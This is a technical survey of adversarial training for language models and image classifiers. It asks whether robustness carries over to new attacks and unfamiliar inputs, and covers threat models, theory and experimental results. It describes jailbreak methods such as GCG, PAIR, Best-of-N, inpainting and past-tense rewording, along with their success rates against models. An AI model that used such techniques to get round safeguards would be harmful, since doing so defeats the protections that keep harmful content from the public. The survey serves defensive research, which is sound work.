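# Adversarial training of language models: does it keep behaviour as intended on new attacks and unfamiliar inputs?

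## What adversarial training is and what counts as a new attack

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, pair each one with the behaviour they want, and train the model on the pairs. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Companies now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The hard question is whether a model trained on some attacks also behaves properly on attacks and ordinary inputs that were not in its training.

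Learned refusals can be narrow. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to only 1 of 100 harmful requests when a user made them directly. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a second model reword each request as a question about how people did the thing in the past. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 57 of the 100 requests after one rewording, and to 88 within twenty attempts. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, still name past-tense rewording and translation as simple inputs that get past adversarially trained models.

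### Intended behaviour and threats to it

Intended behaviour is what the developer wants on a given input: refusing harmful requests, ignoring planted instructions, and still helping with legitimate tasks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper sceptical of the field's progress, that a defence can trivially make a model safe but useless by having it refuse everything. Milder forms of this fault are called over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

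A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. It may arise naturally, as when users write in a language that safety training covered poorly, or an attacker may choose it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats small perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks as three separate problems. Requests reworded in the past tense to get past a refusal are hard to place in that scheme, because they are ordinary English but were chosen as an attack.

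A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override those of the developer or user. Wallace and colleagues call it direct when the user types it into the chat, and indirect when it is in outside material that the model reads while working, such as a web page or the output of a tool. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks are mostly used to get content that is harmful to the public, whereas injections target particular users, for example by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

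No model withstands an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the limits on what the attacker may change, what it may know and what resources it may use. In *GPT-Red*, for example, the attacker may alter a single tool response or some unprivileged files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it alters, and it may query the target model a limited number of times.

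Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute gradients, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs, with or without the probabilities behind them. They allow the attacker a lot of computing power because, they argue, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours offers no real security.

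### The two-step objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input and its correct output, drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. The symbol δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, which is the part of the threat model that the formula can express. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from y.

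The inner part of the formula holds θ fixed and finds the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the changed input. For images, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner search. It starts from a random point in the allowed region around a picture, computes which direction each pixel should move to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, and pulls back any pixel that is outside the limit. After a number of these steps, the altered picture becomes a training example with its correct label. Training on it changes the model a little, and the search starts again on the next batch of pictures. An attack that developers recompute against the current model in this way is an in-loop attack. Collecting attacks once and training on the fixed set takes less compute.

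Adversarial training minimises the robust risk, which is the average over inputs of the worst loss an allowed change can cause. If the robust risk is close to zero, practically no change in S fools the model on inputs from 𝒟. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S, and real training uses only a finite sample of 𝒟.

Language models need a different loss, because a prompt has no single correct reply in the way a picture of a cat has a correct label. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, and Hu and colleagues use much the same recipe. For a harmful request they take one harmful answer and one refusal, and the core of the loss is

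$$\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}} \mid x+\delta)\; -\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta)$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each reply. Lowering this makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. Pushed far enough on its own, it could also teach the model to refuse everything, so both groups add a term that holds the model close to its normal behaviour on ordinary conversations.

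Defining S is the harder problem. An image researcher can allow each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and the result still looks like the same picture. Text has no equivalent limit because tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, are discrete and can't be changed by a small fraction as pixel values can. Counting edits does not help much either, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

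Rando and colleagues add a deeper reason. The limit on pixel changes stood in for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. If someone edits a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is right and there has been no attack. With jailbreaks, the requirement does not depend on the input, because the model should never produce the harmful content, whatever the prompt. The problem itself therefore sets no limit on S, and researchers almost always leave the attacker's search unbounded.

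Training still needs a set S of allowed changes to the request, so developers choose one. Dékány and colleagues list the usual choices: all rewordings of the request, the request followed by any string of a given number of tokens, or small shifts in the request's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. Shifting embeddings again allows the small continuous changes that suit gradient methods, but most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text a person could type.

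### The attacks

A handful of attacks recur in the research, some as training material and some as tests.

- GCG produces optimised token strings. It uses the model's gradients to swap tokens in a string appended to the request until a compliant answer becomes likely, and the result usually looks like gibberish. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it. By the count of Nasr and colleagues, one 20-token string takes 500 steps of 512 queries each.
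- BEAST builds token strings by beam search, which extends several promising strings at once and keeps the best. It needs no gradients, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) puts it at 25 to 65 times faster than attacks that optimise with them.
- PAIR uses an attacker model that writes a prompt in natural language, sees the reply and revises. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, found that a handful of queries was often enough.
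- Best-of-N makes many random variations of a prompt and stops when one works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that its success rate climbs with the number of samples N, closely enough to a power law that they could forecast it from a tenth of the samples.
- Inpainting runs the problem backwards. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, fix the harmful answer and have a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text given the rest, generate prompts that fit it.
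- Human red-teaming means people writing and refining attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

### Four degrees of novelty

Whether an attack counts as new depends on which attacks the training included. For example, a developer might have trained a model to refuse harmful requests followed by 20-token GCG strings.

The least novel test is a stronger run of the attack used in training, such as GCG with more steps or restarts. If the model fails, the search during training was too weak to find the worst inputs in the set it was allowed to search. A slightly more novel test uses a different method under the same threat model. For example, BEAST, limited to 20 appended tokens and given the same access as GCG, searches the same space differently and may find strings that GCG never reaches.

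A changed threat model is a larger step because it allows inputs that the original S did not contain. The attacker may rewrite the whole request, as PAIR does, spread it over several messages, or plant an instruction in a document that the model will read. Even a perfect solution of the training objective would not guarantee the intended behaviour on these inputs.

Natural inputs that nobody optimised, such as a harmful question that happens to be in another language or tense, are the furthest from the training set-up. Hu and colleagues describe them as valid inputs just outside the distribution that training covered, and propose distinguishing them from optimised inputs by whether they work on many models. Prompts that are likely to draw a harmful answer given how language is generally used tend to work across models, because models learn from much the same text, while a string tuned to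 one model's quirks tends to fail on others.

Some cases fall between a new attack and an unfamiliar input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 88% success rate partly reflects a search, because it counts the best of twenty rewordings. The 57% from a single rewording is closer to the effect of a natural input, though the researchers still chose the tense. Inpainting also falls in between. It samples prompts that fit the answer instead of tuning them to the target model, but an attacker can draw many prompts and needs only one to work.

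The order ranks attacks by their distance from training, not by their strength. A stronger run of GCG may break a model that copes well with translated requests. Two other terms group attacks differently. A held-out attack is one whose method played no part in training the model under test. This excludes the stronger run but almost no other attack in the order. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence. An attack can easily be held-out without being adaptive, and Nasr and colleagues complain that most published tests of defences use such attacks, applying old prompts or generic search methods unchanged.

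### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack produces the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the denominator is the number of goals (usually harmful requests) and one goal may involve hundreds of attempts. If a single try on a request works with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 64% when p = 5% and K = 20. A rate therefore means little without the number of tries. It also depends on who or what judges whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if the reply is harmless.

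The best-of-all success rate is the share of test cases in which at least one attack in a set succeeds. It can be far higher than any of the single rates that go into it. Take ten harmful requests and three attacks, with a cross wherever the attack gets a harmful answer:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | × | | | × | | | × | | | | 30% |
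| PAIR | | × | | | × | | × | | | | 30% |
| Best-of-N | | | × | | | | | × | × | | 30% |
| At least one | × | × | × | × | × | | × | × | × | | 80% |

Each attack succeeds on three of the ten requests, but together the three attacks succeed on all except requests 6 and 10, a combined rate of 80%. If they had all succeeded on the same three requests, the combined rate would have been 30%. The average of the individual rates is 30% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

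Real models show the same pattern. Dékány and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, that had gone through latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations (the vectors a model computes at layers after the input). Plain requests and six attacks each succeeded at most 30% of the time, but the combined success rate was 52.5%. Even the low individual rates may partly reflect damage to the model rather than safety. It scored 22.9% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the undefended version scored 56.2% and guessing would give 25%.

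A high combined rate can also come from a single attack. Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, another open model, after it was trained against perturbed embeddings. Inpainting succeeded on 88% of requests, PAIR on 13%, GCG on 4%, and best-of-N and repeated plain requests on none. The combined rate was also 88%. Without inpainting, it would have been at most 17%, the sum of the other rates.

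## What theory guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Developers only have a sample of the inputs over which the robust risk is averaged. Hu and colleagues therefore separate the population robust risk, taken over the whole distribution, from the empirical robust risk, taken over the training examples. Training does not quite minimise even the empirical risk, because the attack it relies on may miss the worst change to an input. If R_found is the average loss that this attack reached, then

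$$R_{\text{pop}} = R_{\text{found}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}}$$

The search error is never negative, since the true worst change is at least as bad as the worst one found. The coverage error is usually positive after training, because developers fitted the model to the training examples and not to the rest of the distribution. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training researchers have worked mostly on the search error and neglected the coverage error.

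When a developer trains a model on harmful requests followed by 20-token GCG strings, it is a search failure if another 20-token string breaks the model on one of those requests. If the model withstands every such string but answers a harmful request that was not in the training set, that is a coverage failure. The classification depends on S, the set of allowed changes. If the model answers a past-tense version of a training request, that is a coverage failure here, but it would be a search failure if S included rewordings. Inputs count towards neither error if S excludes them and they practically never occur in natural language, as with gibberish strings when S contains only rewordings.

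An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the two errors are separate in practice. They trained one version of Llama3-8B against perturbed embeddings, using a strong search on a fixed set of requests, and it withstood best-of-N but usually failed against inpainting. Another version, trained on freshly generated prompts with no search, failed on only 23% of requests against inpainting but on 88% against best-of-N. The 23% makes this version look somewhat more robust than it is, because its training prompts came from the same diffusion technique as the inpainting attack.

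### The worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier there is no search error, because a short calculation gives the worst change exactly. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the positive class if the sum w·x is above zero. Suppose the positive class is correct. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to ε pushes each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the sum by ε|wᵢ| per coordinate. An attacker with a Euclidean budget may move the whole input a distance of ε, and does best by moving it straight against w. The margins that remain are

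$$w\cdot x - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 \quad\text{(per-coordinate budget)} \qquad\qquad w\cdot x - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 \quad\text{(Euclidean budget)}$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. Take x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), ε = 0.4 and two sets of weights, both of length 1:

| Weights | w·x | Margin, per-coordinate budget | Margin, Euclidean budget |
|---|---|---|---|
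| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 |

Spreading the weights uses more evidence, but it also lets the per-coordinate attacker change the output through four coordinates instead of one, so the better choice depends on the attack. With larger budgets, the wrong choice produces errors. Only the spread weights fail at a per-coordinate budget of 0.7, and only the single weight fails at a Euclidean budget of 1.0. A compromise such as (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) withstands both attacks, though only narrowly in the per-coordinate case.

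### When no compromise exists

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a task in which no compromise works. Each input has one strong coordinate, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and d weak coordinates, which are noise with an average shifted slightly toward the label. For example, with 10,000 weak coordinates each shifted by 0.02, the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

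An attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to 0.04 can make all the weak coordinates favour the wrong answer on average, but hardly moves the strong one. A second attacker, who can change any coordinates by a combined total of up to 2, can flip the strong coordinate from +1 to −1 but has little effect on the sum of the weak ones, which averages 200. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's error rate, averaged over these two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved nearly the same result for small pixel changes paired with rotations and shifts of a picture.

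They warn that the task is far simpler than real data. The conflict they measured on image classifiers in 2019 was only partial. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a model trained against changes limited in size at each pixel kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained against changes limited in total size kept 66.2% under its own. A single model trained on both kept 61.1% when the attacker could pick the more damaging attack for each picture, compared with the 66.2% it could have reached without conflict.

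Robustness to two attacks does not guarantee robustness to a blend of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on per-pixel changes and on rotations. It classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker had to choose one kind of change, and 56.0% when the attacker could apply part of each. Training on a list of attacks has the same limit, because the training loss covers the listed attacks but not their combinations.

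### Why robustness can take more data

The term ε‖w‖₁ also helps explain why robust learning may need more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class. The noise in each coordinate is about d^(1/4), much larger than the signal. Even so, a classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weight vector has at most 1% error on new points, because the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates.

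This cancellation does not limit the attacker, because ‖w‖₁ adds up absolute values. Suppose the learner uses the average of n examples as its weights. The signal contributes about d to the margin, while the noise left in the weights lets the attacker subtract about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n. The classifier withstands this only if n is above roughly ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, since any learning algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples misclassifies nearly half of the attacked points, however much computing power it has. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows with √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000.

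The proof needs only one perturbation per class, which is the same for every point in the class and every learning algorithm. A fixed shift in the data would therefore cause the same failures, even without an attacker who studies the model.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, rounding to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar rounding step helped on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no difference on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted the training pictures almost perfectly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly, compared with about 87% without an attack. Text is also discrete, but a reworded request already consists of valid tokens, so rounding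 would leave it unchanged.

Hu and colleagues cite this result and the great variety of language to explain why small fixed sets of harmful requests leave language models vulnerable. The theorem makes their explanation plausible, but it concerns Gaussian points, so it gives no estimate of how many prompts a language model would need.

### A bound on the coverage error

Developers can also generate prompts instead of collecting them. Hu and colleagues do so by inpainting from known harmful answers, which is the basis of their training method. They prove that the robust risk on the generated prompts, R_diff, stays close to the population risk if the generator is accurate:

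$$\lvert R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}} \rvert \le 2M\varepsilon$$

The loss must stay between −M and M. In this formula ε is a limit on the generator's average error over harmful answers, not an attack budget. The error for one answer is the total variation distance between the distributions of natural and generated prompts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of prompts. If 10% of the natural prompts for an answer were in the past tense and the generator never used that tense, the distance would be at least 0.1. The proof uses the standard fact that if two distributions are ε apart in this sense, the averages they give for a loss between −M and M differ by at most 2Mε.

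Suppose the loss is the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of the refusal, clipped to between −5 and 5, and that it averages −3 on generated prompts. A refusal is then typically about 20 times as likely as the harmful answer. If ε = 0.02, the population average can differ from −3 by at most 0.2, so it is at most −2.8 and a refusal is still about 16 times as likely. If ε = 0.8, the two averages can differ by as much as 8. The population average could then be as high as 5, the maximum possible loss, so the bound rules nothing out.

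The theorem takes ε as given, but ε is hard to estimate for long texts, where small differences at each token can add up to a large distance. M is also a problem because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so M may be very large unless developers clip the loss. Hu and colleagues propose clipping in their appendix, but in their experiments they removed the loss thresholds of the method they built on because doing so improved robustness.

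The bound also covers only prompts paired with harmful answers. Hu and colleagues write the population risk as an average over all prompts and answers in the main text, but their proof in the appendix defines it only over these pairs. The bound therefore does not apply to harmless requests and cannot rule out over-refusal.

Even where the guarantee applies, it limits only the average loss, and an attacker can choose prompts where the loss is high. A model with a loss of −3 on 99% of natural prompts and +5 on the other 1% would have a reassuring average of −2.92. Someone who drew 100 of those prompts at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works as an attack.

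As empirical support, Hu and colleagues report that inpainting's success rate on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22% as they raised the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16. This is good evidence that coverage matters but weaker evidence for the theorem, because drawing more prompts from the same generator leaves ε unchanged.

A related method changes the weights of the training examples instead of adding to them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, train against the worst reweighting of the examples within a set distance of equal weights, so prompts the model handles badly count for more. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if any prompt outside the training set gets weight. The method can therefore improve behaviour on rare kinds of prompt in the training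 set, but it gives no guarantee for kinds that are missing.

### From short suffixes to long ones

Long GCG strings tend to be stronger attacks than short ones, but they take more time and memory to compute, so developers would like to train on short strings and still be safe from long ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that to defend against an appended string of length m, it is enough to train on strings with length on the order of √m.

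Their proof concerns a much simpler system than a language model, a transformer with a single attention layer and no non-linear steps. Its prompt is a list of N solved examples of a regression problem, each a point in d dimensions with the output that a hidden linear rule assigns to it. A final point follows without its output, and the model has to predict it. The attacker appends m further examples and may move each of their points by a limited distance. Fu and colleagues replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. They also assume a particular starting point for the weights and an attack not much longer than the original prompt. Under these conditions,

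$$\text{robust risk} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{m_{\text{test}}^2}{m_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

In the last term, an attacker's effect on the squared error grows with the square of the number of examples it controls. Training against m_train such examples makes the model rely less on its prompt by a factor of about m_train², which reduces the attacker's effect by about m_train⁴ because the error is squared. The last term is therefore the same for a model trained on 10 altered examples and facing 100 as for one trained on 20 and facing 400.

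This keeps the bound from growing with the length of the attack but does not make it small. The exact theorem behind the formula includes a fixed term equal to four times the error of a model that always predicts zero. The bound would therefore also hold for a model that became robust by ignoring its prompt, the regression equivalent of refusing everything.

Fu and colleagues then trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack was also GCG, the correlation between its success rate and √m_test / m_train was above 0.7 on every model. Training with 20 tokens lowered success rates by at least 30% in all settings, and training with 50 tokens took about 50% longer. These results are good evidence that training on short strings helps against longer ones, but weaker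 evidence for the square root, because any quantity that rises with the attack's length and falls with the training length would also tend to correlate with the success rate.

The pattern was less regular for other methods of finding strings. On Llama-3-8B the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, another greedy search. For two further attacks the correlation mostly disappeared because training had brought their success rates close to zero.

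Attacks that do not append a string at all showed where the length argument stops. The table gives success rates by the length of the training strings:

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 48% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 17% | 25% | 26% |

Training on gibberish strings gave some protection against PAIR's natural-language prompts, but longer strings did not increase it. The success rate of DeepInception, which uses prompts written by people, fell from 76% to zero on Vicuna-7B once the training strings had 20 tokens. The theorem does not explain the difference between these two attacks, because both lie outside the set of changes it covers.

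### From perturbed embeddings to typed text

Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, which takes even less compute. It also protects against attacks typed as text, although few perturbed embeddings correspond to actual text. Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation based on the same regression problem in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. In-context learning theory concerns how a transformer learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

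They add an embedding matrix W to the simplified transformer, so that it converts each point into an embedding before processing it. During training, the attacker may move every embedding by up to r. In the test, it may move the original points of the last m examples by up to ρ. The bound is

$$\text{robust risk} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1 + m\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + r^4}\right) + O(1)$$

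The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger training radius r lowers the bound. This is because, in this linear setting, moving a point by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value, so a large enough ball around the embedding contains every embedding the attacker can reach.

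The proof again uses a replacement for the true loss and a special starting point. It also requires embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs, a mild condition, since a language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its embedding dimension. As r grows, the solution Fu and Wang derive shrinks towards predicting zero whatever the prompt, so a falling bound does not show that the model remains useful.

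The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values both hurt. Fu and Wang turned this into a training method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to the loss of continuous adversarial training:

$$\beta \sum_i \big(\sigma_i(W) - \bar{\sigma}(W)\big)^2$$

The penalty pulls the singular values towards their mean, and β sets its strength. They compared the two methods on six open models and six text attacks, and measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the answers to those of an older OpenAI model:

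| Model | GCG success, continuous → ER-CAT | PAIR success, continuous → ER-CAT | Answers preferred, continuous → ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% → 15.6% | 13.4% → 4.6% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 16.8% | 15.2% → 13.6% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.8% → 16.0% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% → 2.4% | 5.0% → 3.8% | 45.7% → 29.7% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, and their results on Llama-2-7B support this. On Vicuna-7B, the method made answers much better but somewhat reduced robustness against all six attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, answers got much worse and the BEAST attack's success rate rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

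These experiments test the theory only loosely. In the main comparison, Fu and Wang kept the perturbation radius at 0.05 for every model, so the results do not show whether a larger radius helps as the bound predicts. They also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.5 in continuous training and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna-7B became more useful and less robust. When they varied β between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, neither robustness nor usefulness changed in a consistent direction, which they attribute to the optimiser rescaling the gradients.

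## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Adversarial training has been studied longest in image classifiers, and one of its most thorough tests used Go programs. Success is easier to define in both than in language, because a picture has a correct label and a game has a winner. The experiments date from 2017 to 2024, so the systems they tested are now old.

### Why the training attack has to be strong

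Early adversarial training on images often used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes little compute. It calculates the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the worst allowed change for a linear classifier, but a deep network's loss is not linear, so one long step can miss the worst point. A network trained this way can learn to handle the points that the step reaches and still be wrong elsewhere in the allowed region. According to *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), adding a random step before the gradient step is enough to break such a model. Training on a fixed collection of altered pictures has a similar weakness, because the pictures are not updated as the model changes.

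The same effect made many other defences look better than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker. The paper developed attacks that could find the damaging changes that still existed. Adversarial training was among the defences that held up under this examination.

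Mądry and colleagues had evidence that projected gradient descent, the attack they used during training, left little search error. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures with nearly the same loss, so any change that caused a much higher loss was too isolated for this kind of search to find. Their best models correctly classified 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs under the strongest attacks they tried. The CIFAR-10 figure is low, but it was a real gain against an attacker with full access to the model.

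### Perturbations that training left out

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far this kind of robustness carries over to other changes. They trained 48 models against eight attacks, mainly on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested the models trained on per-pixel or Euclidean limits against six attacks those models had not seen in training. One of these limited the total size of the changes, one warped the picture, and one altered its compressed JPEG form. The other three optimised fog, snow or a striped noise pattern to fool the model.

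Some attacks are much harder to withstand than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore scored a model against each attack A as

$$\text{score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{model's accuracy under } A \text{ at strength } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on } A \text{, at strength } k}$$

The table gives some of the results. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as models trained on the attack being tested. The per-pixel limits are on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

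| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score against per-pixel attack | Mean score against six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Per-pixel, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
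| Per-pixel 8 and Euclidean 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training against stronger per-pixel attacks also helped against the held-out attacks up to a limit of 4, but beyond 8 it made the held-out attacks more effective. A developer who tested only the per-pixel attack would choose the model trained with a limit of 16, although the model trained with a limit of 4 does better on both the held-out attacks and ordinary pictures.

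Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, though their results are slightly better than that suggests. Euclidean training raised the mean held-out score from 14.0 to 50.7 and helped against every held-out attack except fog, including some that look nothing like small pixel changes. About half of the attainable robustness was still missing.

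Adding a second attack to the training did little to close the gap. The best model trained on both per-pixel and Euclidean attacks scored 50.9 and took twice the compute. These two attacks may be too alike to add much variety, but variety alone isn't enough either. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against optimised warping transferred poorly to other kinds of change and sometimes reduced robustness to them. One possible reason is Tramèr and Boneh's theoretical conflict between perturbations.

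Some of the gain could be achieved without training on any attacks. AugMix, which randomly mixes simple alterations of each training picture, raised a standard network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. Training on about a billion extra pictures raised another network's score less, from 13.4 to 19.0. Later progress on unforeseen attacks seems to have been limited. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), a position paper, found little work on the problem and little theory of when robustness should carry over to such attacks. It describes a regularisation method that helps considerably with imperceptible changes, but stronger regularisation lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

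### Natural changes in the pictures

Classifiers in use also receive unaltered photographs that differ from their training data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the models used a robustness measure, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. The tests of natural shifts used new photographs and video frames, all unmodified.

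More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so a raw comparison would credit robustness measures with gains that come from accuracy alone. Taori and colleagues used two quantities to separate them:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}) \qquad\qquad \tau = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \text{acc}_{\text{new, without the measure}}$$

Here β gives the accuracy on the new pictures expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Effective robustness, ρ, is the gain over that expected accuracy. Relative robustness, τ, is the gain over the same kind of model without the intervention. Suppose adversarial training lowers a model's standard accuracy from 76% to 60% and its accuracy on the new pictures from 62% to 54%. If ordinary models with 60% standard accuracy typically get 48% on the new pictures, then ρ is 6 points and τ is −8 points.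 The adversarially trained model loses less accuracy on the new pictures than expected from its standard accuracy, but a user would still be better off with the original.

On ImageNetV2, a test set collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set, effective robustness to small adversarial changes was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness to natural changes (correlation −0.05). Taori and colleagues also tested models on sets of similar video frames and counted the worst prediction in each set, which resembles an attack with small perturbations. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two video collections, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the gain usually did not make up for the lost accuracy.

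The one clear exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On it, a model with adversarial training and a denoising component gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness. Paintings do not resemble photographs with slightly altered pixels, so similarity to the training attack can't fully explain the gain. The denoising component also makes it hard to say how much adversarial training contributed.

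Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped across several natural distribution shifts, but its benefits were uneven. On ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points in the best case.

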